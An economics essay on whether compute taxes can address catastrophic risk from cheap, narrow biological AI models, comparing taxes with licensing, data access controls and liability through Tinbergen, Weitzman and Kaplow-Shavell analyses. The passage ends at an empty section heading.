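# Why taxes may be the wrong instrument for catastrophic risk from low-compute AI models

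## What a compute tax is and which dangerous models it misses

A compute tax is a charge on the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI), but proposals differ in what they tax. The economist Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, distinguishes a tax on the stock of hardware, meaning chips and data centers, from a tax on the flow of computation through them. One option in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) is a flow tax that each company would pay according to the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A training-compute tax is narrower, covering only the operations used to train a particular model.

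Most of the public argument over compute taxes concerns jobs and government revenue. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, evaluates taxes on compute, robots and tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes) as part of a larger study of how governments could raise money once machines do much of the work. Reason Foundation's critical commentary, *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, divides supporters of the tax into those who want to slow job losses and those who want a new source of revenue in case wages shrink. Neither group is mainly concerned with disasters. Yet a few AI models that need little computing power to train might still help someone cause a pandemic or a mass poisoning, and a tax based on compute would charge their developers almost nothing.

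### Smoke, damage and price

Suppose a factory's smoke does $150 of damage per tonne to its neighbours' health and laundry. Neither the owner nor the customers pay for that damage, so the factory emits more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay. Economists call this an externality: a cost that an activity puts on people who neither chose it nor receive payment for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts that the British economist Arthur Pigou used industrial smoke as an example in 1920 and justified taxes as a remedy. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, makes whoever causes an externality pay its cost.

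At $150 a tonne, the tax leads factories to cut pollution only where doing so is worth the cost. One factory can filter its smoke for $100 a tonne, so it does. Another would have to spend $400 a tonne, so it pays the tax and keeps polluting. This is the right result, because the filter would cost more than the damage it prevents. The government doesn't need to know what a filter costs, but it does need to know how many tonnes are emitted and how much damage each tonne does to the neighbours.

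Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, concede that a firm may treat the tax as a fee and continue for as long as the activity stays profitable. That is tolerable for soot pollution, but less so when money cannot undo the harm.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe has an expected harm of $100 million. In principle, a corrective tax on a risky activity equals its expected harm. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic AI risk as an externality, since developers collect the gains while everyone else, including future generations, shares the danger. But they regard the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative. For large models with both beneficial and harmful uses, they suggest a tax on unusually high profits, which raises money from the firms that gain most but doesn't put a price on any particular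 danger.

### Why training compute attracts tax designers

To train a model, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit large amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

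Training compute has practical advantages as a tax base. A developer can estimate it before training begins, from the design of the model and the amount of data. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. The tax would also fall on a small number of rich firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, on optimistic prices, and ten times that for 10²⁶. Governments have already used training compute in regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations. Both rules use compute to decide which models are covered, while a tax would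 use it to calculate how much a developer owes.

Training compute is somewhat related to danger because of a pattern researchers call scaling laws. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, tend to make fewer prediction errors as their training compute grows. Models that make fewer errors tend to have more abilities, which tend to create more ways of doing damage. Each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but still call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use a threshold to choose which models to inspect, and would rely mostly on tests of the models to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

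Even among general-purpose models, a measure based on training compute misses some dangerous ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful first screen but notes that they ignore inference (running a finished model). A developer can stay under a threshold and still reach advanced capabilities by fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on a modest, specialised dataset) or by using more computation for each answer. Small models are also improving quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open language models and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen roughly tenfold in a year, though he warns that developers may tune models to the benchmarks.

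Puri then asked whether regulators could lower their compute limits. He simulated fraud, disinformation and deepfake campaigns and compared their compute use with that of legitimate work, including protein-structure prediction for biomedical research. Every legitimate workload he profiled needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the research. The campaigns cause frequent, moderate harm rather than rare catastrophes, but harmless work could need more compute than harmful work in biology too.

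### Narrow high-hazard models

A narrow high-hazard model is a specialised model that is cheap to train and could contribute to a rare and very severe harm. Most examples are biological AI models, which are trained mainly on biological data such as genetic or protein sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews how these models can predict the shape of a protein, estimate the effect of a mutation, and generate new proteins or stretches of DNA. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

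The same skill is often both useful and dangerous. A model that predicts which mutations help a virus evade antibodies would help a vaccine designer, but also somebody who wanted such a virus. Chan and colleagues describe a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers reversed that goal, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate poisons within hours, including known agents. A change that takes hours adds little computation, so a tax on training compute would have been about the same for the medical and toxic versions.

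These models are also cheap. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models, Heim and Koessler report, and the quality of the data matters much more to what they can do. The 2023 US order allowed for the difference with a separate, lower reporting line of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000. A tax that doubled the price of compute would add another $70,000, which is a nuisance to a university laboratory and no obstacle to a well-funded group with bad intentions. Suppose the government instead wanted the tax on that small model to reach $7 million. The same rate per operation would then add $700 million to a general-purpose training run of 10²⁵ operations, whatever that larger model was for. (A tax need not charge the same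 rate for every operation, and its defenders make a good deal of that.)

The size of the danger is disputed. Nobody has yet published an AI design for a novel human pathogen together with laboratory proof that it works, according to Chan and colleagues, and turning a genetic sequence into a living virus still requires laboratory skills and access to a laboratory. In a randomised study of 153 participants that they cite, chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In another study, of biosecurity tasks done entirely on computers, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, and calls for larger studies to confirm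 this. Much of this evidence concerns chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about specialised models.

People who want precautions now do not claim to know the odds. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that forecasters keep misjudging how AI will develop and that the worst case is worth preventing even if its timing is unknown. This is a reasonable argument for caution but a poor basis for a tax rate, which has to be a specific number.

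The line between narrow and general models is also blurry. Chan and colleagues note that Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, has designed new protein binders (proteins made to attach to a chosen target) on its own, and that laboratory experiments validated them. A compute tax would reach an expensive model of that sort but miss a cheap specialised tool that the model, or a person, might use.

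### Four instruments and one disagreement

Governments can tax activities that create such a risk or require a licence for them, among other options. A tax makes an activity more expensive but lets the developer decide whether to go ahead. Its effect depends on applying it to something measurable that rises and falls with the danger. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved the person, facility or product, however much the developer is willing to pay.

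Controlled data access applies one step earlier, to the data used to train a model. Only vetted users may reach a hazardous dataset, and only under conditions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a narrow band of new pathogen data and leaving the vast majority of biological data open, on the grounds that data controls may be unusually effective when computing power is easy to get. Finally, liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, which gives a developer a reason to take care beforehand. This incentive weakens when the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause.

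The claim to be tested is that licensing, controlled data access or liability will handle catastrophic risk from narrow high-hazard models better than any schedule of tax rates could. This is a strong claim because it covers every possible schedule, and economists have a serious argument against it. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) observes that a limit is in effect a tax schedule that charges nothing up to the permitted quantity and a prohibitive amount beyond it. A government free to choose any schedule can therefore copy a limit exactly, and can usually improve on it. Kaplow and Shavell show that the best schedule sets the tax equal to expected harm at each level of the activity, even when the government is unsure how bad the harm will be. They suspect that many people prefer limits because limits seem safer against a very large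 harm, and they reject the idea that uncertainty favours limits.

Their proof assumes that the government can observe the level of the externality, which for a factory means the tonnes of smoke. Training compute does not measure the externality from a biological model, as the reversed drug-discovery model illustrates, so changing the shape of a compute tax schedule does not help with such models.

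A defender of taxes can propose a domain-differentiated tax, whose rate depends on a model's field, so that a developer who trains on pathogen data pays far more per operation than one who trains on news articles. This meets the objection, but officials must then decide which models belong to the dangerous class, as a licensing authority would. Rules that apply to a model because of its class, rather than a measured quantity, are category regulation. The tax might still be useful because it would raise money for oversight and allow a developer to proceed with a medical project that is worth the charge. A large part of the disagreement is about whether anyone should be able to buy that permission.

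No single kind of evidence can settle this question. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which a tax works better than a ban, but whether biological AI meets them is an empirical question. Counts of existing models can show whether compute, or anything else an official could tax, is higher for the dangerous ones. Surveys of experts can show whether their estimates of the risk are close enough to set a tax rate. Some developers have withheld virus data from their models, and the results help show whether controlling data improves safety. Those results are not direct evidence about taxes, although a tax looks better if the alternatives fail. The regulation of older dangerous goods shows how licences, bonds and compulsory insurance work in practice, though explosives and pathogens are easier to lock up than files. Legislatures have sometimes set taxes so high that they worked as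 bans, and courts then had to decide whether those charges were still taxes.

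## The Tinbergen rule and what one tax can be asked to do

Besides protecting jobs and raising money, lawmakers might want a compute tax to slow the training of frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose systems) and to reduce releases of dangerous biological models that need little compute to train. The standard economic result on using one policy for several aims comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952).

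### Targets and instruments

Economists describe an economy with equations that link quantities such as tax rates, wages and employment. They usually put in the tax rate and solve for employment. Tinbergen reversed this by starting with the level of employment the government wants and solving for the tax rate. Employment is then a target, a quantity the government wants to bring to a chosen value, and the tax rate is an instrument, a quantity it can set directly.

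Under the Tinbergen rule, a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. This follows from school algebra, where two equations with one unknown have no solution unless they happen to agree. With too few instruments, a policy is inconsistent, in Tinbergen's term, because no setting reaches all the targets. With spare instruments, the policy is indeterminate because many settings would work, and the government has to specify its aims more exactly to choose one.

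Here is an example with invented numbers. Each one-point rise in a compute tax cuts frontier training by 1% and cuts releases of narrow high-hazard models by 0.05%. The effect on the narrow models is weak because computing power is such a small expense for their developers. The government wants a 10% cut in frontier training and a 5% cut in hazardous releases. If t is the tax rate in points, it needs both of these to be true:

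- frontier training: 1 × t = 10
- hazardous releases: 0.05 × t = 5

A rate of 10 meets the frontier target but cuts hazardous releases by only 0.5%, a tenth of what the government wanted. Meeting the release target takes a rate of 100, which stops frontier training altogether. Under this tax, the percentage cut in frontier training is always twenty times the cut in hazardous releases, so a single rate could hit both targets only if the government wanted cuts in exactly that ratio.

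A compromise rate doesn't help much. If the government picks the rate that minimizes the sum of the squared misses on the two targets, that rate is about 10.2, so hazardous releases barely change. If it gives the miss on hazardous releases a hundred times the weight, the best rate rises to 28. Frontier training then falls by nearly three times the intended amount, and hazardous releases still fall by only 1.4%.

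The rate of 100 is not a reliable estimate, because it assumes that effects are linear, which is reasonable for small changes but not for large ones. A real compute tax would still have the same problem as long as its effect on the narrow models was so much weaker than its effect on the large ones.

### What counts as a second instrument

The government needs another instrument, and licensing is an obvious candidate. If a licensing authority can reduce hazardous releases without affecting frontier training, the government can set the compute tax at 10 and leave the remaining 4.5% to the authority.

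It is tempting to conclude that the Tinbergen rule favours licences over taxes, but it doesn't. The rule concerns the number of independent instruments and has no bearing on their kind. Suppose the government skips licensing and puts a separate levy on training with pathogen data. Each point of the levy cuts hazardous releases by 1% and frontier training by 0.1%, because a few frontier developers use such data too. If s is the rate of the levy, the government needs:

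- frontier training: 1 × t + 0.1 × s = 10
- hazardous releases: 0.05 × t + 1 × s = 5

A compute tax of about 9.5 and a levy of about 4.5 satisfy both. A domain-differentiated tax sets at least two rates, so it counts as at least two instruments. The Tinbergen rule is therefore an objection to a single uniform rate but not to every schedule of rates.

Adding a tax helps only if it affects the targets in a different proportion from the existing tax. A tax on data-center electricity might cut frontier training by 0.8% per point and hazardous releases by 0.04%. This is the same twenty-to-one ratio as the compute tax, so using both taxes achieves nothing that the compute tax couldn't achieve alone.

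Suppose the second tax is a tax on tokens, and its effects differ only slightly from those of the compute tax. Each point cuts frontier training by 1% and hazardous releases by 0.06%. The equations now have a solution, but it is a token tax of 450 points and a compute subsidy of 440 points, which no legislature would pass. Satisfying the rule means that a solution exists, but the government may still be unable to carry it out.

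A useful second tax therefore needs a base that officials can measure and that is much larger for hazardous models than for harmless ones. Whether such a base exists is a question of fact. The choice between a price and a limit for the second instrument is a separate question, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974.

### Giving each instrument its own target

Even with enough instruments, officials can use them badly. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, considered a country with a fixed exchange rate. Its government wanted full employment without inflation, and it wanted payments into the country to match payments out. It could change interest rates and its own budget, and each affected both targets. Under the Tinbergen rule, two instruments are enough for two targets. Mundell asked what would happen if the government assigned one target to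 each instrument and kept adjusting.

If the government uses interest rates to manage foreign payments and the budget to manage employment, the gaps from both targets shrink with each round of adjustment. If it swaps the assignments, the payments deficit grows with each round. A higher interest rate reduces spending, as a tighter budget does, but it also attracts foreign capital, so it has a relatively stronger effect on payments. Mundell's general principle is to pair each policy with the objective on which it has the greatest relative effect, which officials judge by comparing how strongly each policy affects one target with how strongly it affects the other.

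The same thing happens with the invented compute tax and pathogen levy. Suppose officials use the compute tax to control frontier training and the levy to control hazardous releases. They set the tax at 10, then the levy at 4.5, then trim the tax to 9.55, which puts them almost exactly on target. If they reverse the assignment, they raise the compute tax to 100 to get the 5% cut in hazardous releases. Frontier training collapses, so they turn the levy into a subsidy of 900 points to revive it. The subsidy sharply increases hazardous releases, and they have to raise the compute tax to 18,100.

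With the sensible assignment, a finance ministry could run the compute tax and a biosafety agency could run the controls on dangerous models, each adjusting its policy to its own target without negotiating every change with the other. But this method depends on feedback. Mundell points out that officials can tell which way to move each policy from conditions they observe, such as a recession combined with a payments deficit. No comparable statistic exists for the chance of an engineered pandemic. A biosafety agency could count releases of certain models, but decades might pass without a disaster whether its policy was right or wrong.

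### When nobody is sure what a policy will do

The simple algebra also assumes that officials know how strongly each instrument works. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, dropped this assumption and found that the best policy generally uses every available instrument, even for a single target, much as a careful investor spreads savings over several companies.

Suppose officials care only about the 5% cut in hazardous releases, and they can use licensing, controlled data access or both. Each unit of effort on either measure cuts releases by 1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the errors for the two measures are unrelated. Officials want to minimize the average squared miss, where the miss is the gap in percentage points between the actual cut and 5%. If they use licensing alone, they should apply 4 units rather than 5, because each extra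 unit adds uncertainty as well as effect. The average squared miss is then 5. If they use both measures, they should apply about 2.2 units of each, which lowers the average squared miss to about 2.8.

This gain shrinks if both measures tend to fail for the same reason, such as a developer working abroad. The calculation also treats cutting too much as just as bad as cutting too little. That may suit interest rates, but a government that fears a pandemic would rather overshoot, so it would push harder on both measures than the calculation implies.

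Brainard's result gives some support to keeping a tax alongside a licence, since the tax might work where the licence fails, but how much support depends on the tax's side effects. In the invented example, every extra 0.05% cut in hazardous releases also cuts frontier training by 1%. A government that had already reached its frontier target would be giving up a lot of training for a little extra protection.

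### What Faivre and Cen want from AI taxes

Faivre and Cen think taxes on AI can discourage harmful activity by pricing it, redistribute gains and costs that fall unevenly, and pay for oversight, and they design a different tax for each purpose. A corrective tax should fall on something that is close to the harmful activity and that the firm can reduce. A redistributive tax can fall on profits above a threshold. A tax that pays for oversight can fall on whatever makes oversight necessary, such as very large training runs, at a rate no higher than oversight requires. They advise lawmakers to settle the objective first, and they welcome combining several taxes. This is close to the Tinbergen rule, although they reach it by thinking about tax design.

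Several of the American proposals they list are mainly about sharing money. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI firms, based on their stock. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology firms, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental mitigation. Neither would give a small laboratory much reason to withhold a dangerous model.

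Faivre and Cen also make a practical case for taxes. Firms already know how to file them, and tax authorities already audit firms and hold records to check their filings against. A small company can rely on its usual accountant, whereas new AI rules might force it to hire consultants or build a compliance team. In the US Congress, tax legislation can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote. A bill to license biological models would probably need a supermajority.

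Taxes have a political advantage, since a government that can pass a tax this year may prefer it to a licensing law that never passes. Their administrative advantage is narrower. It holds for things that tax offices already know how to check, such as profits and sales, or that utilities already meter, such as electricity, but it weakens when the tax has to identify hazardous models. Faivre and Cen themselves describe how hard it is to define an AI developer or an AI activity, and they expect firms to relabel a system or change it slightly to escape a definition. Albrecht, who opposes compute taxes altogether, expects lobbyists to fight over every exemption, including one for medical AI. Tax inspectors also have no special skill in telling a vaccine model from a model that could help someone build a pathogen.

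Faivre and Cen conclude that taxes should complement other rules, not replace them. They see a tax partly as a way to fill gaps while governments develop the expertise for audits and other checks. They also doubt that harms such as privacy loss and discrimination belong in a tax system, because a price implies that a certain amount of violation is acceptable. They don't include catastrophe among those harms, but they also worry that firms developing AI unsafely would pay the tax and carry on.

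### Collecting money and deterring danger

A tax collects money only from activity that continues, so a government that wants revenue and a government that wants to stop the activity will choose different rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers would spend $10 billion a year on frontier training without a tax, and that each percentage point of tax cuts this spending by $100 million. A 10% tax leaves $9 billion of spending and collects $900 million. A 50% tax collects $2.5 billion, the most any rate can raise, and a 100% tax ends the spending and collects nothing.

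The conflict is sharper for narrow high-hazard models because there is so little spending to tax. If developers spend $10 million a year on them and respond in the same way, no levy can raise more than $2.5 million. A levy that nearly ended the releases would be a success for safety, but it would raise almost nothing to pay for the inspectors.

A government can avoid the problem by raising the money from a different activity, with a low tax on a broad base such as all frontier training, and spending it on a body that licenses the few hazardous models. In the example, a 1% tax collects $99 million and cuts frontier training by 1%. For comparison, Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute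 requested $73 million for 2027.

Albrecht argues that compute is too narrow a base to raise much revenue, because funding something like a universal basic income would take enormous tax rates, and the economic waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate. That is a good argument against funding a universal basic income with a compute tax. But a licensing body would need far less money, and a 1% tax causes roughly a hundredth of the waste of a 10% tax. A 1% tax would also give companies little reason to move their training runs abroad, which is another of his objections.

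The funding requirement is also less strict than the targets in Tinbergen's equations. The licensing body needs only a minimum sum, so the government keeps some freedom to set the rate for other reasons, as long as the tax raises enough.

Tobacco laws provide two precedents for directing revenue to a specific purpose. Companies pay user fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco, although Faivre and Cen note that such a fee is legally different from a general tax. California raised its tobacco taxes after a 2016 ballot measure and spent part of the revenue on prevention programmes in schools, as the law required. Without a similar requirement, a legislature can spend the revenue from an AI tax on anything, and the licensing body may get none of it.

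A regulator's source of funding can also affect its decisions. An agency funded by fees from the hazardous models it approves loses income whenever it refuses one. Funding it through a broad tax on frontier training removes this incentive to approve models, but makes the agency depend on a handful of large companies with the means to lobby for exemptions. If those companies trained less or won a lower rate, the budget for supervising pathogen models would shrink even though those models were as dangerous as before.

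## Prices or quantity limits: the economic theory

A government that wants a second instrument aimed at hazardous models can charge developers for each release or cap the number of releases. The charge is a price instrument, because developers decide how many models to release given the charge. The cap is a quantity instrument, and a complete ban is a cap of zero. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard comparison of the two. Weitzman observed that most economists had at least a vague preference for prices while other people leaned towards limits, and he found little in economic theory to support either preference as a general rule.

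Weitzman treated the regulated thing as a good, such as clean air, rather than a bad, such as smoke. Here the good is the avoided release of narrow, high-hazard models that developers would otherwise have published for anyone to download. Avoiding a release has a cost because the developer gives up sales or scientific credit, or pays for a safer way to share the model.

### When costs are known

Write B(q) for the benefit to society, in money, of avoiding q releases, and C(q) for the cost to developers. The government wants B(q) − C(q) to be as large as possible. B′(q) is the marginal benefit, or the value of avoiding one more release, and C′(q) is the marginal cost. As long as the marginal benefit is higher, avoiding another release is worthwhile, so the best point q* is where the two are equal:

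B′(q*) = C′(q*) = p*

Suppose the marginal benefit and marginal cost of avoiding a release are both $10 million when developers avoid ten releases. The government can order developers to avoid ten releases, or it can charge $10 million per release and let them choose. If it charges, developers will give up every release worth less than $10 million to them. That is ten releases, so the price and the limit have the same result.

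Weitzman argued that a government needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, contrary to the common view that prices require less. In both cases, it must know the marginal benefit and marginal cost at the optimum.

### When costs are uncertain

In practice, the government has to act before it knows what avoiding releases will cost. It could announce a different price or limit for every possible situation, but Weitzman thought such a list would be too expensive to draw up and too hard to understand, so he compared one fixed price with one fixed limit. He admitted that there was no good theoretical reason to consider only those two, and his critics later based their reply on that point.

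Call the best fixed limit q̂. Near q̂, Weitzman treated marginal cost and marginal benefit as straight lines:

- marginal cost = C′ + α + C″ × (q − q̂)
- marginal benefit = B′ + β + B″ × (q − q̂)

C′ and B′ are now the expected values at q̂, and they are equal because q̂ is the best limit. α is the government's error about cost. It averages zero, and its variance σ² measures how large the errors tend to be. β is the error about benefit and also averages zero. C″, the slope of marginal cost, is positive because each extra avoided release costs more than the last. B″, the slope of marginal benefit, is negative because each extra avoided release is normally worth a little less than the last. A steep marginal benefit curve has a B″ far below zero.

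Under the limit, developers avoid q̂ releases whatever α turns out to be. Under a price, which the government should set at C′, they keep avoiding releases until their actual marginal cost reaches C′. Solving α + C″ × (q − q̂) = 0 gives:

q − q̂ = −α/C″

Developers therefore avoid fewer releases than planned when costs are high, and more when costs are low. Call this shift x. Its effect on benefits minus its effect on costs is:

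(B′ + β)x + ½B″x² − (C′ + α)x − ½C″x²

B′ and C′ cancel. The term βx averages zero as long as errors about benefit have nothing to do with errors about cost. Since x equals −α/C″, the term −αx averages σ²/C″, and the two squared terms together average ½(B″ − C″)σ²/C″². The total is the average advantage of the price over the limit, which Weitzman called Δ:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

A positive Δ means that the price is better. Its sign depends only on whether the benefit curve is steeper than the cost curve.

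For example, suppose σ² = 1 and C″ = 1, and marginal cost is equally likely to be $1 million higher or lower than expected. The limit requires developers to avoid ten releases, and the price is $10 million per release. If B″ = −4, then Δ = −1.5, so the limit is better by $1.5 million on average. When costs are high, developers facing the price avoid only nine releases. They save $10.5 million by not avoiding the tenth, but avoiding it would have been worth $12 million to society. When costs are low, they spend $9.5 million to avoid an eleventh release, which is worth only $8 million. If B″ = −0.25, then Δ = +0.375, so the price is better. When costs are high, avoiding the tenth release would cost $10.5 million but be worth only $10.125 million.

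The advantage of prices over limits, Δ, falls towards minus infinity if the benefit curve gets very steep or the cost curve gets nearly flat, but it becomes very large and positive only with a rare combination of slopes. For example, if twenty laboratories could each give up a release at a cost of about $10 million, a charge of $9 million would stop none of the releases and a charge of $11 million would stop them all. A small error in the charge would therefore produce a large error in the number of releases. Weitzman concluded that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer limits because limits avoid very bad mistakes.

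### Uncertainty about the harm

Under this result, uncertainty about how bad the harm might be does not by itself favour a limit. It is uncertainty about the benefit of avoiding harm, and the benefit error β dropped out of the calculation. Suppose avoiding a release might be worth $5 million more or less than expected. Under the price, developers still avoid nine or eleven releases, depending on their own costs. The benefit error makes some of these outcomes worse and others better, and on average it cancels.

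Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, found that when only the damage is uncertain, taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights all have the same expected value. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, treated benefits as known because uncertainty about them that is unrelated to costs affects every instrument equally. A small chance of an enormous pandemic raises the expected harm, which is a reason for a higher tax or a tighter limit. It favors a limit over a tax only if it also makes the benefit curve steeper.

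The exception is uncertainty about benefits that is correlated with uncertainty about costs. Weitzman gave the formula in a footnote, and Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, took up the question after two decades in which most environmental economists had treated benefit uncertainty as irrelevant. If the covariance of the two errors is c, a positive number when high costs go with high benefits, the formula becomes:

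Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²) − c/C″

In the example with the flat benefit curve, Δ was +0.375. A covariance of 0.5 lowers it to −0.125, which makes the limit better than the price. Under a price, developers avoid fewer releases when costs are high, and positive correlation means that avoiding releases is worth the most at those times.

Positive correlation is plausible for biological AI models. A developer whose model turns out to be unusually good at designing proteins gives up more by withholding it, and the same skill might make the model more dangerous. Kaplow and Shavell thought economists could usually ignore correlation, because a pollutant's effect on the human body has little to do with the cost of a filter. Their argument is reasonable for smoke but less convincing for a model whose usefulness and danger come from the same ability. The correlation could also be negative, for instance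 if the laboratories with the most valuable models had the best safeguards. A negative correlation would favour a price.

### Rescue flights, pass-or-fail tests and many developers

Weitzman's formula leaves out several practical matters that he mentions in footnotes. One footnote describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Offering a price per flight would be efficient, since the airlines with the lowest costs would volunteer. But nobody would know in advance how many flights they would supply, and too few would be disastrous. Weitzman thought it would undoubtedly be better to order airlines to supply a fixed number, even at a higher total cost.

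Kaplow and Shavell reply that limits are no easier than taxes to change quickly in an emergency. If unusual weather makes smoke dangerous one day, telling firms to cut emissions takes as long as telling them that the tax has gone up. This answers the claim that limits are faster, but not Weitzman's worry about the rescue, that a price leaves the total uncertain.

In another footnote, Weitzman pointed out that recording how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine is difficult or impossible, while checking whether the mine has installed a particular technology is fairly easy. A price is at a serious disadvantage when a pass-or-fail test is easy and continuous measurement is difficult. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes have the advantage of pricing measurable activities without prescribing technical requirements. A data center's electricity use can be taxed this way. For a pathogen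 model, an inspector could check whether the developer left out a listed set of virus sequences, but nobody has a way to measure how much the model adds to the chance of a pandemic.

In theory, taxes compare better with quotas as the number of developers grows. When many producers have unrelated costs, their errors partly cancel in the total, and a uniform price leads the producers who can avoid releases most cheaply to do most of the avoiding. In Weitzman's version for many producers, with the steep benefit curve from the example, a uniform price does worse than individual quotas by 1.5 with one developer, equally well with four, and better by 0.4 with twenty.

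A tax could have an advantage in biological AI because the field has many small laboratories, and those that can cut back at the lowest cost would cut back most. That advantage disappears if all of them face the same cost shock, such as a new technique that makes every model more valuable. A government can also get much of the saving with a limit, by fixing the total number of permits and letting developers trade them. Both a tax and tradable permits assume that one developer's release does as much harm as another's, as with tonnes of the same gas. This is doubtful when one model designs toxins and another sorts cell images.

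### Kaplow and Shavell's reply

Kaplow and Shavell accept Weitzman's algebra but reject the choice he set up, because his result holds only when the government must use one fixed tax rate. If each extra release does more harm than the last, the tax on each can rise too. They consider this practical, since income taxes already have rising rates and taxpayers look up what they owe in a table.

In the steep case, B″ = −4. If developers avoid exactly ten releases, avoiding one more is worth $10 million, and this value rises by $4 million for each release fewer that they avoid. A schedule equal to harm charges developers those same amounts. When costs are high, they avoid 9.8 releases instead of 10, and marginal cost and the marginal charge are both $10.8 million. (Fractions make sense if the numbers are averages over many years.) When costs are low, they avoid 10.2, and both are $9.2 million.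 In each case developers do what a government that knew their costs would want. The table gives the average gain over the best fixed limit, in millions of dollars.

| Instrument | Steep benefits (B″ = −4) | Flat benefits (B″ = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed limit | 0 | 0 |
| Best single price | −1.5 | +0.375 |
| Schedule equal to harm | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The schedule is the best choice in both columns. The government can set it knowing only the harm at each level, but to choose the best single price or limit, it would also need to know how likely the different costs were.

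When the harm itself is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell set the tax equal to the expected harm at each level. They imagine a benevolent dictator who knows a firm's costs but not the true harm, and who chooses the precautions that minimise the firm's cost plus the expected harm. A firm that pays the tax minimises the same sum out of self-interest, so the tax achieves everything the dictator could. A limit is a special case of a tax schedule, so it can't do better. They add that the government can estimate firms' costs from how they respond to a tax, whereas firms that comply with a limit don't reveal their costs.

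This is a convincing answer to Weitzman on his own terms, but the schedule's advantage over a limit can be small. Kaplow and Shavell expect limits to be substantially worse than the best tax. In the example with steep benefits, though, the limit falls short of the best schedule by only $0.1 million, while a single tax rate falls short by $1.6 million. The schedule's advantage over the limit is σ²/(2(C″ − B″)), which shrinks towards zero as the benefit curve gets steeper. When the curve is very steep, a modest administrative cost could cancel this advantage, and Kaplow and Shavell leave administrative costs and politics out of their comparison.

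A steep tax schedule also has to rise at the right model size. Sammet and Wale designed a tax on AI training based on a model's number of parameters and the amount of data. They considered a formula that keeps the tax low for small models and raises it sharply near the size thought to be dangerous, but they preferred a straight line. If the tax on a dangerous model is a trillion dollars, and a technical advance makes a model of half the size just as dangerous, the straight line still gives a tax of $500 billion, which is unaffordable. Under the steep formula, the tax might fall to $1 million. Their proposal has a different gap, since they designed it to spare narrow models, which they assumed pose no existential risk.

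### Mixed schemes

A government can also combine a price with a limit. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, worked out such schemes for pollution. Kaplow and Shavell describe these schemes as superior to a single-rate tax or a limit alone. The reason, according to Weitzman (2018), is that a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on quantities includes a price alone and a limit alone as special cases, so the best combination cannot do worse than either.

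In the steep case, suppose the government requires developers to avoid ten releases but lets them fall short for a fee of $10.8 million per release. It also pays them $9.2 million for each release they avoid beyond ten. Developers then avoid 9.8 releases if costs are high and 10.2 if costs are low, the same as under the schedule equal to harm. The match is exact only because the example has two possible costs. With more possible costs, one fee and one payment would come close to that schedule.

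A hybrid scheme for biological models could ban open release of the few types that officials consider most dangerous and charge for release of the milder ones. This would use prices for what they do best, which is sorting out which moderately risky releases are worthwhile. But Newell and Pizer (2000) noted in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that governments had rarely, if ever, used hybrid policies, although economists had known of their advantages since the 1970s.

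### When harm has a catastrophic threshold

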